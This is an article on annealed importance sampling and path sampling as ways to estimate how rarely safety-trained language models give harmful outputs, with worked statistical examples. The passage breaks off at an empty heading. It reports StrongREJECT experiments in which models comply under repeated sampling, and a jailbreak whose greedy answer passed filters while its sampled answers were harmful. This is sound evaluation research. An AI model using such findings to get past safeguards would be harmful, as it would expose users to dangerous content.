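# Annealed importance sampling and adaptive path sampling for estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs

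## What is being estimated, and why is counting not enough?

Annealed importance sampling and path sampling are methods from computational statistics that use random simulation to estimate quantities too small or too awkward to compute directly. Statisticians use them mainly in Bayesian inference, to compare models of the same data. Going directly from a distribution that is easy to sample to one that is hard to sample is difficult, so both methods go through a series of intermediate distributions, each slightly different from the one before.

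Language models pose a similar problem. A model with safety training may comply with a dangerous request only once in a million attempts, and a developer can't estimate that rate by trying the request a few thousand times. No published study appears to have used either method in its original form to estimate how often a large model produces harmful outputs, so the evidence comes from closely related methods and competing ones.

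### The harm probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and a random draw from those probabilities supplies the next token. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole output. For a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to yₜ,

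p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A prompt x therefore turns the model into a probability distribution over all possible outputs y. The *tested model*, p, is the model whose harmful outputs are in question. The prompt is held fixed, so p(y) is short for p(y | x). The definition of p includes the sampling settings. For instance, raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, which changes p(y) for every output.

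A *judge*, which is a fixed rule or a second model acting as a classifier, labels each output harmful or not. The set of outputs it labels harmful is the *harm event*, H, and the *harm probability* is the total probability of that set:

p(H) = Σ p(y), summed over every y in H.

This number depends on the judge as well as on the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that grades answers in quarter steps from 0 to 1, and counts a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, at least as many outputs would count as harmful. Judges also make mistakes, which matter a good deal when the event is rare. Nobody can compute the sum by listing outputs, because even the small model GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare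 Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

The randomness can also come from the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew prompts at random and had the model always return its most probable next token, so the prompt alone determines the answer. The rare event is that this token matches a chosen target. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same setting in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues and Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary, and p(H) as defined above is that fixed-prompt probability. In deployment, both the prompts and the answers vary, so a model's overall rate of harm is the average of p(H) over the prompts its users send.

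Probabilities this small matter because models answer so many queries. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can look safe throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it processes billions of requests.

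### The error of a count

The obvious estimator draws N outputs from the tested model, passes each to the judge and reports the fraction that come back harmful. On average this fraction equals p(H) exactly. Its standard deviation is √(p(H)(1 − p(H))/N), and dividing by p(H) gives the relative error, which for small p(H) is about

1/√(N p(H)).

The product N p(H) is the expected number of hits, so a relative error of 10%, measured as one standard deviation, takes about 100 hits, however many draws that requires. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) turn this into a rule of thumb of 100/p(H) draws, which is 100 million outputs when p(H) is one in a million and 100 billion when it is one in a billion. Getting within 10% of the true value 95% of the time takes nearly four times as many draws.

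When the harm probability p(H) is 10⁻⁶, an estimator that always returns zero has an absolute error of only one in a million. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures error relative to p(H), which gives an estimate of zero a relative error of 100%. Counting usually produces that estimate. With 10,000 draws, the count is zero 99% of the time, and in the other 1% of runs the estimate is 10⁻⁴ or more, at least a hundred times too high. Even the enormous samples that researchers use for reference values can have large relative errors. Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of such a reference count at about 48% for a probability of 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to little more than four expected hits.

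A count of zero still gives an upper bound on p(H). The chance of no hits in N draws is (1 − p(H))ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p(H) is close to 3/N. So if N draws produce no hits, we can say with 95% confidence that p(H) is below about 3/N. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs the rule with a warning that zero events do not show that a treatment cannot cause the effect. The bound may also suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved event than the true one, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. Ten thousand outputs without a hit give the same bound, 3 × 10⁻⁴, whether the harm probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹². Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million outputs without a hit.

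### One answer against ten thousand

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a small sample can miss. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing refusals, and left out all jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around safety training. Five open-weight models with safety training answered each request once by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, and 10,000 times by random sampling at temperature 1.0. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

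| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models by current standards. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the right-hand column is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, not the share of its answers that were harmful. A request with a harm probability of only 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in that many draws, so the column mostly shows how many requests have a harm probability of roughly 10⁻⁴ or larger. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples the order reversed.

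A greedy answer is one fixed output, so labeling it harmful or safe does not measure the total probability of harmful outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a jailbreak prompt whose greedy answer passed automatic filters and human inspection, while several sampled answers to the same prompt were harmful.

The experiment sampled more than three million outputs per model but still could not estimate the smallest probabilities precisely. Ten hits in 10,000 outputs give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. For the 26% of requests where Llama-3.1-8B never produced a hit, the experiment gives only an upper bound on the probability.

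### Importance sampling

The standard remedy is to sample from a different distribution, one in which harmful outputs are common, and then correct for the change. For a language model this can be an *altered model*, q: a changed copy of the tested model that produces harmful outputs more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the harm probability unchanged,

p(H) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × 1[y in H],

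where 1[y in H] equals 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The sum is now an average over outputs from q. The estimator draws N outputs from the altered model, gives each the *importance weight* w(y) = p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by N. On average it returns exactly p(H), provided that q can produce every harmful output that p can.

Suppose the harm event contains just two outputs, A with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, so that p(H) is one in a million. An altered model produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.05, so both have a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 draws from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Its relative error is about 5.5%. Plain counting would need about 330 million draws to reach the same relative error.

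Now suppose the altered model gives A probability 0.2499 and B only 0.0001. It still produces harmful outputs exactly as often as before, but the weight of A is now 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, the weight of B is 2 × 10⁻³, and B appears in only about one run in ten. The other nine runs give an estimate near 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 20% too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample. When B appears once, the estimate rises to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The average over many runs is still correct, but a single run will usually be too low. This is a failure of *coverage*, meaning that the altered model too rarely produces a kind of harmful output that has real probability under the tested model.

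Researchers disagree about how much such neglect matters. The usual advice is to make q cover every important region of the event. Bai and colleagues argue that this can be overcautious, because a sample of realistic size will probably include nothing from the neglected region, and the estimate then stays close to the truth even though its theoretical variance is huge. Their proof covers a class of light-tailed problems in which covering the most significant region is enough, and they also warn about underestimation. In the example, the shortfall is only 20% because B holds 20% of the harm probability, but for a real harm event nobody knows the neglected region's share in advance.

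Uneven weights are hard to avoid when outputs are long. As Yang and colleagues note, an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each of its tokens, so a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of more than 17,000.

### Effective sample size and the ideal proposal

The usual summary of how uneven the weights are is the *effective sample size* (ESS), roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

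ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) of N weighted samples equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single sample dominates. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random length, where the event is that the project takes more than 70 days. This event occurred in 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. Owen then sampled with the average length of every task multiplied by four. The ESS of 10,000 draws was 4.9, and one draw held 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 draws, the ESS was 7,470 and the estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 1%. The estimate from counting had been about six times too high.

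However, a high ESS can mean very little. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula ignores the event of interest. If q is the same as p, every weight is 1 and the ESS is N, but this is plain counting, whose relative error grows without limit as the event gets rarer. The paper proposes a version that, for a harm event, uses only the weights of the harmful samples. This is a better diagnostic, but it cannot detect harmful outputs that are missing from the sample. In the two-output example with poor coverage, it is about 250 in the nine runs out of ten that miss B, and drops to about 2 when B appears.

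The best possible choice of q, or *ideal proposal*, is the tested model restricted to its harmful outputs:

p(y) 1[y in H] / p(H).

Under this distribution, every draw is harmful and every weight equals p(H), so a single draw would give the exact answer. But computing that weight requires p(H), which is unknown, and drawing the sample requires a way to generate harmful outputs in their true proportions, so the ideal proposal serves as a target to approximate.

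The denominator, p(H), also connects the problem to Bayesian statistics. The function p(y) 1[y in H] is an unnormalised distribution, meaning that its values have the right proportions but do not add up to 1. They add up to p(H), which is called the *normalising constant*. In Bayesian inference, the posterior distribution of a parameter is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the data, divided by a normalising constant called the marginal likelihood (*Optimality in importance sampling*, LLorente and Martino, 2025). If the tested model replaces the prior and the judge's yes or no replaces the likelihood, the marginal likelihood becomes the harm probability. Methods for computing marginal likelihoods are therefore candidates for computing the harm probability.

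Many of those methods rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution without needing its normalising constant. It starts from some output and repeatedly proposes a small random change, keeping or rejecting it using only the ratio of the new output's probability to the old one's (with a correction if changes in one direction are likelier than in the other). The constant cancels in this ratio, so unnormalised probabilities are enough. A random move built this way, so that it leaves the desired distribution unchanged, is a *transition kernel*. Successive samples resemble one another, but averages over a long run still converge to the right values, as the lecture notes *Monte Carlo Methods* explain. The chain does not by itself give the normalising constant, and Llorente and Martino observe that practically every method of estimating one involves importance sampling. When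 the distribution is the ideal proposal, the unnormalised probability is zero at an ordinary refusal and at every neighbouring output, so a chain that starts there has nothing to guide it towards H until it reaches H by chance.

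## How does annealed importance sampling work?

In annealed importance sampling, each sample has a weight that is updated as the sample moves through the intermediate distributions, because the samples never quite match those distributions. *Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal, 1998) introduced the method to statistics. The physicist Christopher Jarzynski had independently described essentially the same method for computing free energies.

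In Bayesian inference, annealed importance sampling can estimate the marginal likelihood, the average of L(θ) over the prior, where L(θ) is the probability of the observed data given the parameter value θ. The prior is easy to sample, but with a lot of data L(θ) is negligible outside a small region. Samples from the prior almost never land there, so a simple average fails for the same reason that counting harmful outputs fails. Neal's worked example compares two regression models of the same 100 data points, and the models differ only in the prior on their coefficients. Using 500 runs per model, each through 1,000 distributions, Neal estimated log marginal likelihoods of −158.68 and −158.24, each with a standard error of 0.04. The difference of 0.44 means the data are about 1.55 times as probable under the second model.

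### The algorithm

Let f₀ be the unnormalised base distribution, with normalising constant Z₀, and let f_K be the unnormalised target distribution, with normalising constant Z_K. The usual intermediate distributions lie on the *geometric path*

f_k(θ) = f₀(θ)^(1 − β_k) × f_K(θ)^(β_k),

where the schedule β₀, β₁, …, β_K rises from 0 to 1. In the Bayesian case f_k is the prior multiplied by L(θ) to the power β_k, so the data count for nothing at first and gradually come to count in full. The β values are *inverse temperatures*, a term from physics: at high temperature (small β) a system moves freely between states, and as it cools it settles into the favoured ones.

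A single run goes as follows.

1. Draw θ₀ from the base distribution and set the weight w to 1. Start with k = 1.
2. Multiply w by f_k(θ_{k−1}) / f_{k−1}(θ_{k−1}), the ratio of the next distribution to the current one at the present state.
3. If k = K, stop. Otherwise, move the state from θ_{k−1} to θ_k with a transition kernel T_k that leaves the k-th distribution unchanged, raise k by one and return to step 2.

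The finished weight is a product of K ratios:

w = [f₁(θ₀)/f₀(θ₀)] × [f₂(θ₁)/f₁(θ₁)] × … × [f_K(θ_{K−1})/f_{K−1}(θ_{K−1})].

The average of w over N independent runs estimates Z_K/Z₀. When the prior sums to 1, Z₀ = 1, so the average estimates Z_K, which is the marginal likelihood or, in the language-model problem, the harm probability.

Without the weights, annealed importance sampling is simulated annealing, an older optimisation technique. Simulated annealing often ends in good states, but it isn't guaranteed to reach different regions in the right proportions, and the weights correct for this.

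### Why the estimate is unbiased

The average of w is correct even though the states of a run are correlated and those after the first need not follow their intended distributions. Neal proves this by treating the whole run as a single draw in ordinary importance sampling. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) presents the proof using two chains.

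The forward chain is the algorithm itself. Writing π_k for the normalised version of f_k, the probability of a sequence of states is

F = π₀(θ₀) T₁(θ₀ → θ₁) T₂(θ₁ → θ₂) … T_{K−1}(θ_{K−2} → θ_{K−1}).

The backward chain is imaginary. It starts with an exact draw of θ_{K−1} from the target and applies the kernels in reverse, down to θ₀. The reversal of T_k is

R_k(θ_k → θ_{k−1}) = T_k(θ_{k−1} → θ_k) π_k(θ_{k−1}) / π_k(θ_k).

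Because T_k leaves π_k unchanged, these reversed probabilities add up to 1, so the backward chain is a probability distribution, B. Every T_k cancels in the ratio B/F, leaving the product of π_k(θ_{k−1})/π_{k−1}(θ_{k−1}) for k from 1 to K, which is the weight w multiplied by Z₀/Z_K. The average of B/F over forward runs is the sum of B over all sequences, which is 1, so the average of w is exactly Z_K/Z₀.

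The proof requires each kernel to leave its own distribution unchanged, and each distribution to give some probability to every state that the next one allows. The kernels do not have to mix, that is, bring the state close to a fresh draw from π_k. In the extreme case where the kernels do nothing, every state equals θ₀, the product reduces to f_K(θ₀)/f₀(θ₀), and the method becomes ordinary importance sampling from the base, which is unbiased but usually too inaccurate to be useful. Most estimates then fall below the true value, as in the two-output example, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the shortfall can be drastic.

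### A Gaussian example

How much the intermediate distributions help depends on how uneven the weights are. Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020) study this with a shifted Gaussian in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, and a one-dimensional version can be worked out by hand. If the base is N(0, 1) and the target is N(5, 1), each intermediate distribution is N(5β, 1), a bell curve partway between them. The unnormalised densities f₀ = exp(−θ²/2) and f_K = exp(−(θ − 5)²/2) have the same normalising constant, so the true ratio of their constants is 1.

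With K equal steps, the log weight is the average of K terms, 5θ_k − 12.5 for k from 0 to K − 1. Suppose the kernels are perfect, so that each θ_k is an independent draw from N(5k/K, 1). Each term then has variance 25, so the log weight has variance 25/K, and its mean is −12.5/K. When the log weight is Gaussian with variance σ², the effective sample size as a fraction of N is exp(−σ²) in a large sample, which here is exp(−25/K).

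| Steps K | Variance of log weight | ESS as a share of runs | Draws per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7% | 742 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8% | 122 |
| 25 | 1 | 37% | 68 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 128 |

The last column gives the total number of draws needed for one effective sample, which is the K draws in each run times the number of runs needed. Going from one step to 25 cuts this total by a factor of a billion. Beyond 25 steps, the weights become more even, so fewer runs are needed, but the total rises because each run takes more draws.

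Neal derived the same pattern for smooth paths in general. With perfect kernels and many steps, the variance of the log weight is about σ₀²/K, where σ₀² is a constant that depends on the two ends of the path. The most efficient choice is K = σ₀², which makes the variance 1. The constant grows in proportion to the number of independent dimensions, so shifting 20 independent coordinates by 5 each would take 500 steps instead of the 25 needed for one. Doing it in a single step would take about e⁵⁰⁰ draws per effective sample. Equal steps are best in this example because every part of the path is equally hard, which is not true of most paths.

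### Why the logarithm comes out low

People usually report log Z instead of Z, because Z can range over many orders of magnitude. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is too low on average. Suppose an estimator returns a tenth of the true value in ten runs out of eleven, and ten times the true value in the other. Its average is correct, but its base-10 logarithm is too low by 0.82 on average, and a user who runs it once will probably get an answer ten times too small. A non-negative unbiased estimate has at most a 10% chance of being ten or more times the true value, but there is no similar limit on the chance of a large underestimate.

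If the weights are log-normal, the formula for their mean gives the size of the bias. When the log weight has mean μ and variance σ², the average weight is exp(μ + σ²/2). This average equals Z_K/Z₀, so μ is σ²/2 below log(Z_K/Z₀). In the Gaussian example the shortfall is 12.5/K, which matches the direct calculation. The median run therefore returns less than four millionths of the true value with one step and 61% of it with 25 steps.

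The half-variance rule also holds beyond the Gaussian example. According to *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise* (2021), with perfect kernels the shortfall of a single run equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution on the path to the next. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for smooth paths in general, this sum approaches half the variance as the steps become finer.

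Averaging the ratios from N runs before taking the logarithm reduces the bias to roughly (exp(σ²) − 1)/(2N), provided that this value is small. In the Gaussian example, averaging 100 runs of 25 steps would leave a bias of less than 0.01. Averaging the logarithms of separate runs doesn't reduce the bias, so Neal specifies averaging the ratios. Using more steps also reduces the bias. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) used 300,000 intermediate distributions to estimate the normalising constants of image models, but still presented the resulting likelihoods as upper bounds because underestimating the constant overestimates the likelihood. Underestimating a harm probability makes the tested model look safer than it is.

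### What imperfect kernels do

Real kernels are not perfect. The proof still applies, so the average weight remains correct, but the weights become more uneven. In the Gaussian example, suppose each kernel keeps 90% of the state's distance from the current mean and adds enough noise to preserve the variance of 1. The samples then trail behind the moving distribution. With 25 steps, the variance of the log weight rises from 1 to 12.3, and the effective sample size falls from 37% of the runs to about five in a million. Getting back to 37% takes about 475 steps.

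More computation helps with this kind of slow mixing, and Neal tested whether to use it for more distributions or for more moves at each one. The target was a narrow six-dimensional Gaussian. With 200 distributions and ten rounds of moves at each, the variance of the normalised weights (the weights divided by their average) was 1.12. Halving the rounds of moves raised the variance to 2.18, while halving the number of distributions saved the same computer time but raised it to 2.72. It was therefore better to use more distributions with fewer moves at each.

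Kernels that cannot cross between separate regions cause a worse problem. Neal's second target had two peaks, a broad one with a third of the probability and a narrow one with two thirds. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in the narrow peak, because the path gives that peak only about 2.5% of the probability at β = 0.1, and by the time its share grows, the moves are too short to carry a run across. Those 27 runs received very large weights, so the final estimate was still sound, at 7.66 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 1.27 × 10⁻⁴, against a true value of 7.44 × 10⁻⁴. Using two or four times as many distributions barely improved the estimate, because the number of runs reaching the narrow peak did not increase.

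With 100 runs instead of 1,000, the chance that none would reach the narrow peak was about 7%. Neal simulated that outcome by taking the first 100 runs that ended in the broad peak. They gave an estimate of 2.28 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 0.20 × 10⁻⁴, which looked precise but was less than a third of the true value. This is the same coverage failure as in the two-output example. Annealing had made the narrow peak easier to reach than a single step would have, but the weights of the runs that missed it gave no sign that the estimate was too low.

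*Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions* (Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when separate peaks are harmless. Its theorem covers targets with two wells, which are regions of high probability separated by a barrier of low probability. An ordinary Markov chain needs a time that grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, but the computation needed for annealed importance sampling grows only as the square of the height. The theorem requires wells of equal or nearly equal depth, so that both keep a real share of the probability over a range of temperatures. Neal's narrow peak, by contrast, is 128 times as high as the broad one, which is why its share collapses at small β. The constants in the theorem also depend on the dimension in a way that the proof does not make explicit, so the theorem gives no usable step count for a large problem.

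### Resampling and sequential Monte Carlo

In annealed importance sampling, a run whose weight has become negligible still continues to the end, using as much computation as any other. Sequential Monte Carlo samplers instead shift computation toward runs with larger weights. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra gave the general method in *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2006). All N runs, now called particles, advance through the distributions together. After a weight update, the algorithm can *resample* by drawing N new particles from the existing ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then making the weights equal again. Particles with large weights are copied several times, while those with small weights tend to disappear. The kernels then move the copies apart.

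If the algorithm resamples at every step, the estimate of Z_K/Z₀ is a product of averages,

∏_k (1/N) Σ_i f_k(θⁱ_{k−1}) / f_{k−1}(θⁱ_{k−1}),

where i numbers the particles. Annealed importance sampling instead takes the product along each run first and averages afterwards. The sequential estimate is also unbiased, provided that the expected number of copies of each particle is proportional to its weight. A common variant resamples only when the effective sample size drops below a set fraction of N. On a fixed path this keeps the estimate unbiased, although choosing the path or the kernels during the run may not, as Dai and colleagues point out.

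Resampling reduces the error most when the steps are coarse. The formula of Dai and colleagues for the variance of the product lets us compare the error with and without it in the Gaussian example, assuming perfect kernels. With five steps and 1,000 particles, the relative error is about 38% without resampling and 9% with it. With 25 steps, the errors are 4.1% and 3.2%, because the weights have little unevenness left for resampling to remove.

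Syed and colleagues generalise this by measuring the difficulty of a path with a single number, its *global barrier*. In the Gaussian example, the barrier is the distance moved. Under idealised assumptions, the number of steps must grow as the square of the barrier without resampling, but only in proportion to it with resampling. If the target were N(50, 1), annealed importance sampling would need about 2,500 steps, and 1,000 runs would give a relative error of 4.1%. A sampler that resamples could get the same error with 50 steps and 50,000 particles. Both use 2.5 million draws in total. With perfect kernels, then, resampling saves little total work here, but it needs fewer sequential steps, which helps on parallel hardware.

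Del Moral and Doucet (2002), in an earlier report also titled *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, went further, calling resampling crucial and writing that without it the method "collapses if n is too large", where n is the number of distributions. This is compatible with Neal's recommendation to add distributions, because adding them lowers the variance when they divide a fixed path more finely. The runs collapse when each distribution instead adds a further change of fixed size, as when new data keep arriving, because the log weights then spread out without limit.

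Resampling also has drawbacks. All N particles must reach each resampling step before any can continue, and all must stay in memory, whereas annealed importance sampling can finish one run, record its weight and discard it. Particles that share an ancestor are no longer independent, so the error is harder to estimate from the spread of their values. The dependence also makes proofs harder. Agarwal and colleagues report that the known bound on computation for a resampling version of their two-well problem is worse than their own bound for annealed importance sampling, though such bounds may not reflect practical performance.

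Resampling also cannot recover a region that the particles have missed. In Neal's two-peak example, it would copy the 27 or so particles in the narrow peak until they made up about two thirds of the population. The final sample would look well balanced, with even weights, but the estimate would still depend on how many particles happened to enter that peak while the kernels could still move them there. A count of 27 has a relative error of about 19%. Since the narrow peak contributes two thirds of the normalising constant, the count alone would give the whole estimate a relative error of about 13%, compared with a total of 17% for Neal's weighted runs.

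## How does path sampling work, and what does its adaptive version adjust?

Path sampling uses the same kind of intermediate distributions as annealed importance sampling, but it estimates the logarithm of the normalising constant, log Z, directly. It measures how fast log Z changes at each point along the path and adds up the changes, whereas annealed importance sampling multiplies ratios. The adaptive version uses earlier draws to adjust how much time later sampling spends on each part of the path.

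### The path sampling identity

Let β run continuously from 0 at the base distribution to 1 at the target. Let f_β(θ) be the unnormalised distribution at β, with normalising constant Z(β) = Σ f_β(θ). Differentiating log Z(β) gives

d log Z(β)/dβ = Σ [f_β(θ)/Z(β)] × U(θ, β), where U(θ, β) = d log f_β(θ)/dβ.

The term in square brackets is the normalised distribution at β, so the right-hand side is the average of U over draws from that distribution. Write this average as E_β[U]. Integrating both sides gives the identity that Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, call path sampling:

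log [Z(1)/Z(0)] = ∫₀¹ E_β[U] dβ.

Sampling with a Markov chain does not require the value of Z(β), so the identity reduces an unknown constant to a series of ordinary averages. On the geometric path, U is the log of the unnormalised target minus the log of the unnormalised base. In Bayesian inference this difference is the log-likelihood, log L(θ), so the log marginal likelihood is the mean log-likelihood at each β, averaged over all β from 0 to 1.

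Physicists know the identity as thermodynamic integration and have used it to compute free energies since the 1930s. Ogata found it independently in 1989 as a way to compute high-dimensional integrals. Gelman and Meng also derived it independently, then generalised the method to arbitrary continuous paths, including paths that change several parameters at once.

Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2012) show in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* that, on the geometric path, the slope of E_β[U] at any β equals the variance of U at that β. Variance is never negative, so the integrand, E_β[U], never decreases as β increases. This is also why the log weights in annealed importance sampling are biased downward: they add up U at the start of each step, where the integrand is lowest.

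### A worked example with twenty tokens

Suppose an output has twenty tokens, each independently "bad" with probability 0.1. The judge labels the output harmful if ten or more are bad. The binomial distribution gives a harm probability of 7.15 × 10⁻⁶.

The harm event itself can't be the target of a geometric path here, because its unnormalised probability is zero for every harmless output and U would involve the logarithm of zero. A graded score avoids this. Let c(y) be the number of bad tokens, and use the tilted distributions

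f_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(λ c(y)),

with λ rising from 0 to ln 9, which is about 2.197. Each token contributes a factor of 0.9 + 0.1e^λ to the normalising constant, so log Z(λ) = 20 ln(0.9 + 0.1e^λ). At λ = ln 9 this is 20 ln 1.8 = 11.756, and Z is about 127,000. Every token is then bad with probability one half, so the average count is ten, exactly at the threshold.

In this example U is the count, and log Z is the area under the curve of the average count, 20e^λ/(9 + e^λ). The trapezoid rule approximates the area by joining points on the curve with straight lines. With two equal intervals, the points are at λ = 0, ln 3 and ln 9, where the average counts are 2, 5 and 10. The estimate is ln 3 × (1 + 5 + 5) = 12.08. The last column of the table gives the estimates after a correction from Friel and colleagues.

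| Equal intervals | Estimate of log Z | Z too large by a factor of | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.18 | 4.2 | 11.90 |
| 2 | 12.08 | 1.4 | 11.76 |
| 4 | 11.84 | 1.08 | 11.756 |

These figures use exact averages, so all of the error comes from the trapezoid rule, and more draws at the same values of λ would not reduce it. The estimates are too high because the average count rises faster and faster, which puts each straight line above the curve.

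The correction relies on the slope of the curve being a variance. For an interval of width h, it subtracts h²/12 times the difference between the variances at the two ends. The same draws give both the averages and the variances, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. With one interval, the variances are 1.8 and 5, and the correction reduces the overestimate of Z from a factor of 4.2 to about 15%.

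Friel and colleagues tested the correction on a regression model for the strength of 42 pine specimens, whose marginal likelihood has an exact formula. With a standard schedule of ten intervals, the estimated log marginal likelihood was too low by 0.66 on average, which roughly halves the marginal likelihood. The correction changed this to an overestimate of 0.10. With twenty intervals, it reduced the error from 0.16 to 0.004. It increased the running time by about 1%.

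Z is not yet the harm probability. To undo the tilt, multiply Z by an average over draws from the tilted distribution:

p(H) = Z × E_λ[exp(−λ c(y)) × 1[y in H]].

At λ = ln 9, about 59% of draws are harmful. A draw with ten bad tokens contributes 9⁻¹⁰ to the average, and a draw with eleven contributes a ninth as much. The average is 5.61 × 10⁻¹¹, and multiplying it by Z gives back 7.15 × 10⁻⁶.

If Z is known exactly, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 370 draws from the tilted distribution, compared with 14 million by plain counting. If path sampling also has to estimate Z, it takes about 3,700 independent draws, roughly 2,500 spread along the path and 1,200 from the fully tilted distribution. This is still almost 4,000 times fewer than plain counting takes. Independent draws are easy to get here because the tokens are independent, which is not true of real text.

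### Where to put the draws

Besides the integration error, the estimate has a sampling error, because each average comes from a limited number of draws. The size of this error depends on how the draws are spread across values of β. The optimal spread depends on whether those values are fixed or random.

Malnati, Kralj and Olum (2026), in *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration*, fix the values in advance. If σ_j is the standard deviation of U at the j-th value, n_j the number of draws there and w_j the width of the interval that the value represents, the variance of the estimate is

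Σ_j w_j² σ_j² / n_j.

For a given total number of draws, the variance of the estimate is smallest when n_j is proportional to w_j σ_j. The density of draws along the path should therefore be proportional to the local standard deviation.

Gelman and Meng instead draw each β at random from a density, divide U by that density, and average the results. Their optimal density is proportional to √E_β[U²], where E_β[U²] is the variance of U plus the square of its mean. The mean matters because the estimate now also depends on which values of β are drawn. The two rules agree when the mean of U is zero all along the path.

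Both papers' formulas apply to the twenty-token example. The table gives the variance of the log Z estimate from N independent draws, ignoring integration error.

| Placement of λ | Variance of estimated log Z |
|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 44.4/N |
| Random, Gelman and Meng's density | 18.7/N |
| Fixed fine grid, evenly spaced | 17.6/N |
| Fixed fine grid, density proportional to standard deviation | 17.2/N |

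Optimal placement reduces the variance by more than half when λ is random, but by only 2% on a fixed grid, because the standard deviation of the count changes little along this path, from 1.3 to 2.2.

In many Bayesian problems, the standard deviation of log L(θ) varies more with β. Suppose a single parameter has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 100 and a Gaussian likelihood with standard deviation 1 and the same centre. The standard deviation of log L(θ) is thousands of times larger near β = 0 than near β = 1. The optimal rule puts half of all draws below β = 0.01, and an evenly spaced grid needs almost 120 times as many draws for the same variance. This is why many fixed schedules in Bayesian work concentrate their values near zero. For instance, Friel and colleagues compare their adaptive schedule with one that sets the i-th of n values to (i/n)⁵.

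Malnati and colleagues estimate the standard deviations from a first set of draws, use them to place a larger second set, and repeat. They also take one draw at each of many values of β, instead of many draws at a few values. The finer grid nearly eliminates the integration error, and the sampling variance stays about the same. In a toy problem from astronomy, adaptive placement reduced the spread of the estimates by a factor of 2.7, a reduction that would otherwise take about seven times as many draws.

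However, the placement that minimizes sampling error can increase integration error. With two intervals in the twenty-token example, the rule would move the middle point from λ = 1.10 to 1.23, so that each interval covers half of the accumulated standard deviation. The trapezoid estimate would then rise from 12.08 to 12.12, slightly further from the true value.

The error also depends on the shape of the path. Gelman and Meng calculated errors for two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and their formulas apply to N(0, 1) and N(5, 1), the pair from the annealed importance sampling example. With n draws, path sampling on the geometric path with β drawn uniformly at random has a typical error of 8.8/√n in the log ratio. The best path through Gaussians of any mean and width reduces this to 4.0/√n. Halfway along that path the standard deviation is 1.76, so the middle distributions overlap more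 with both ends.

### The adaptive algorithm

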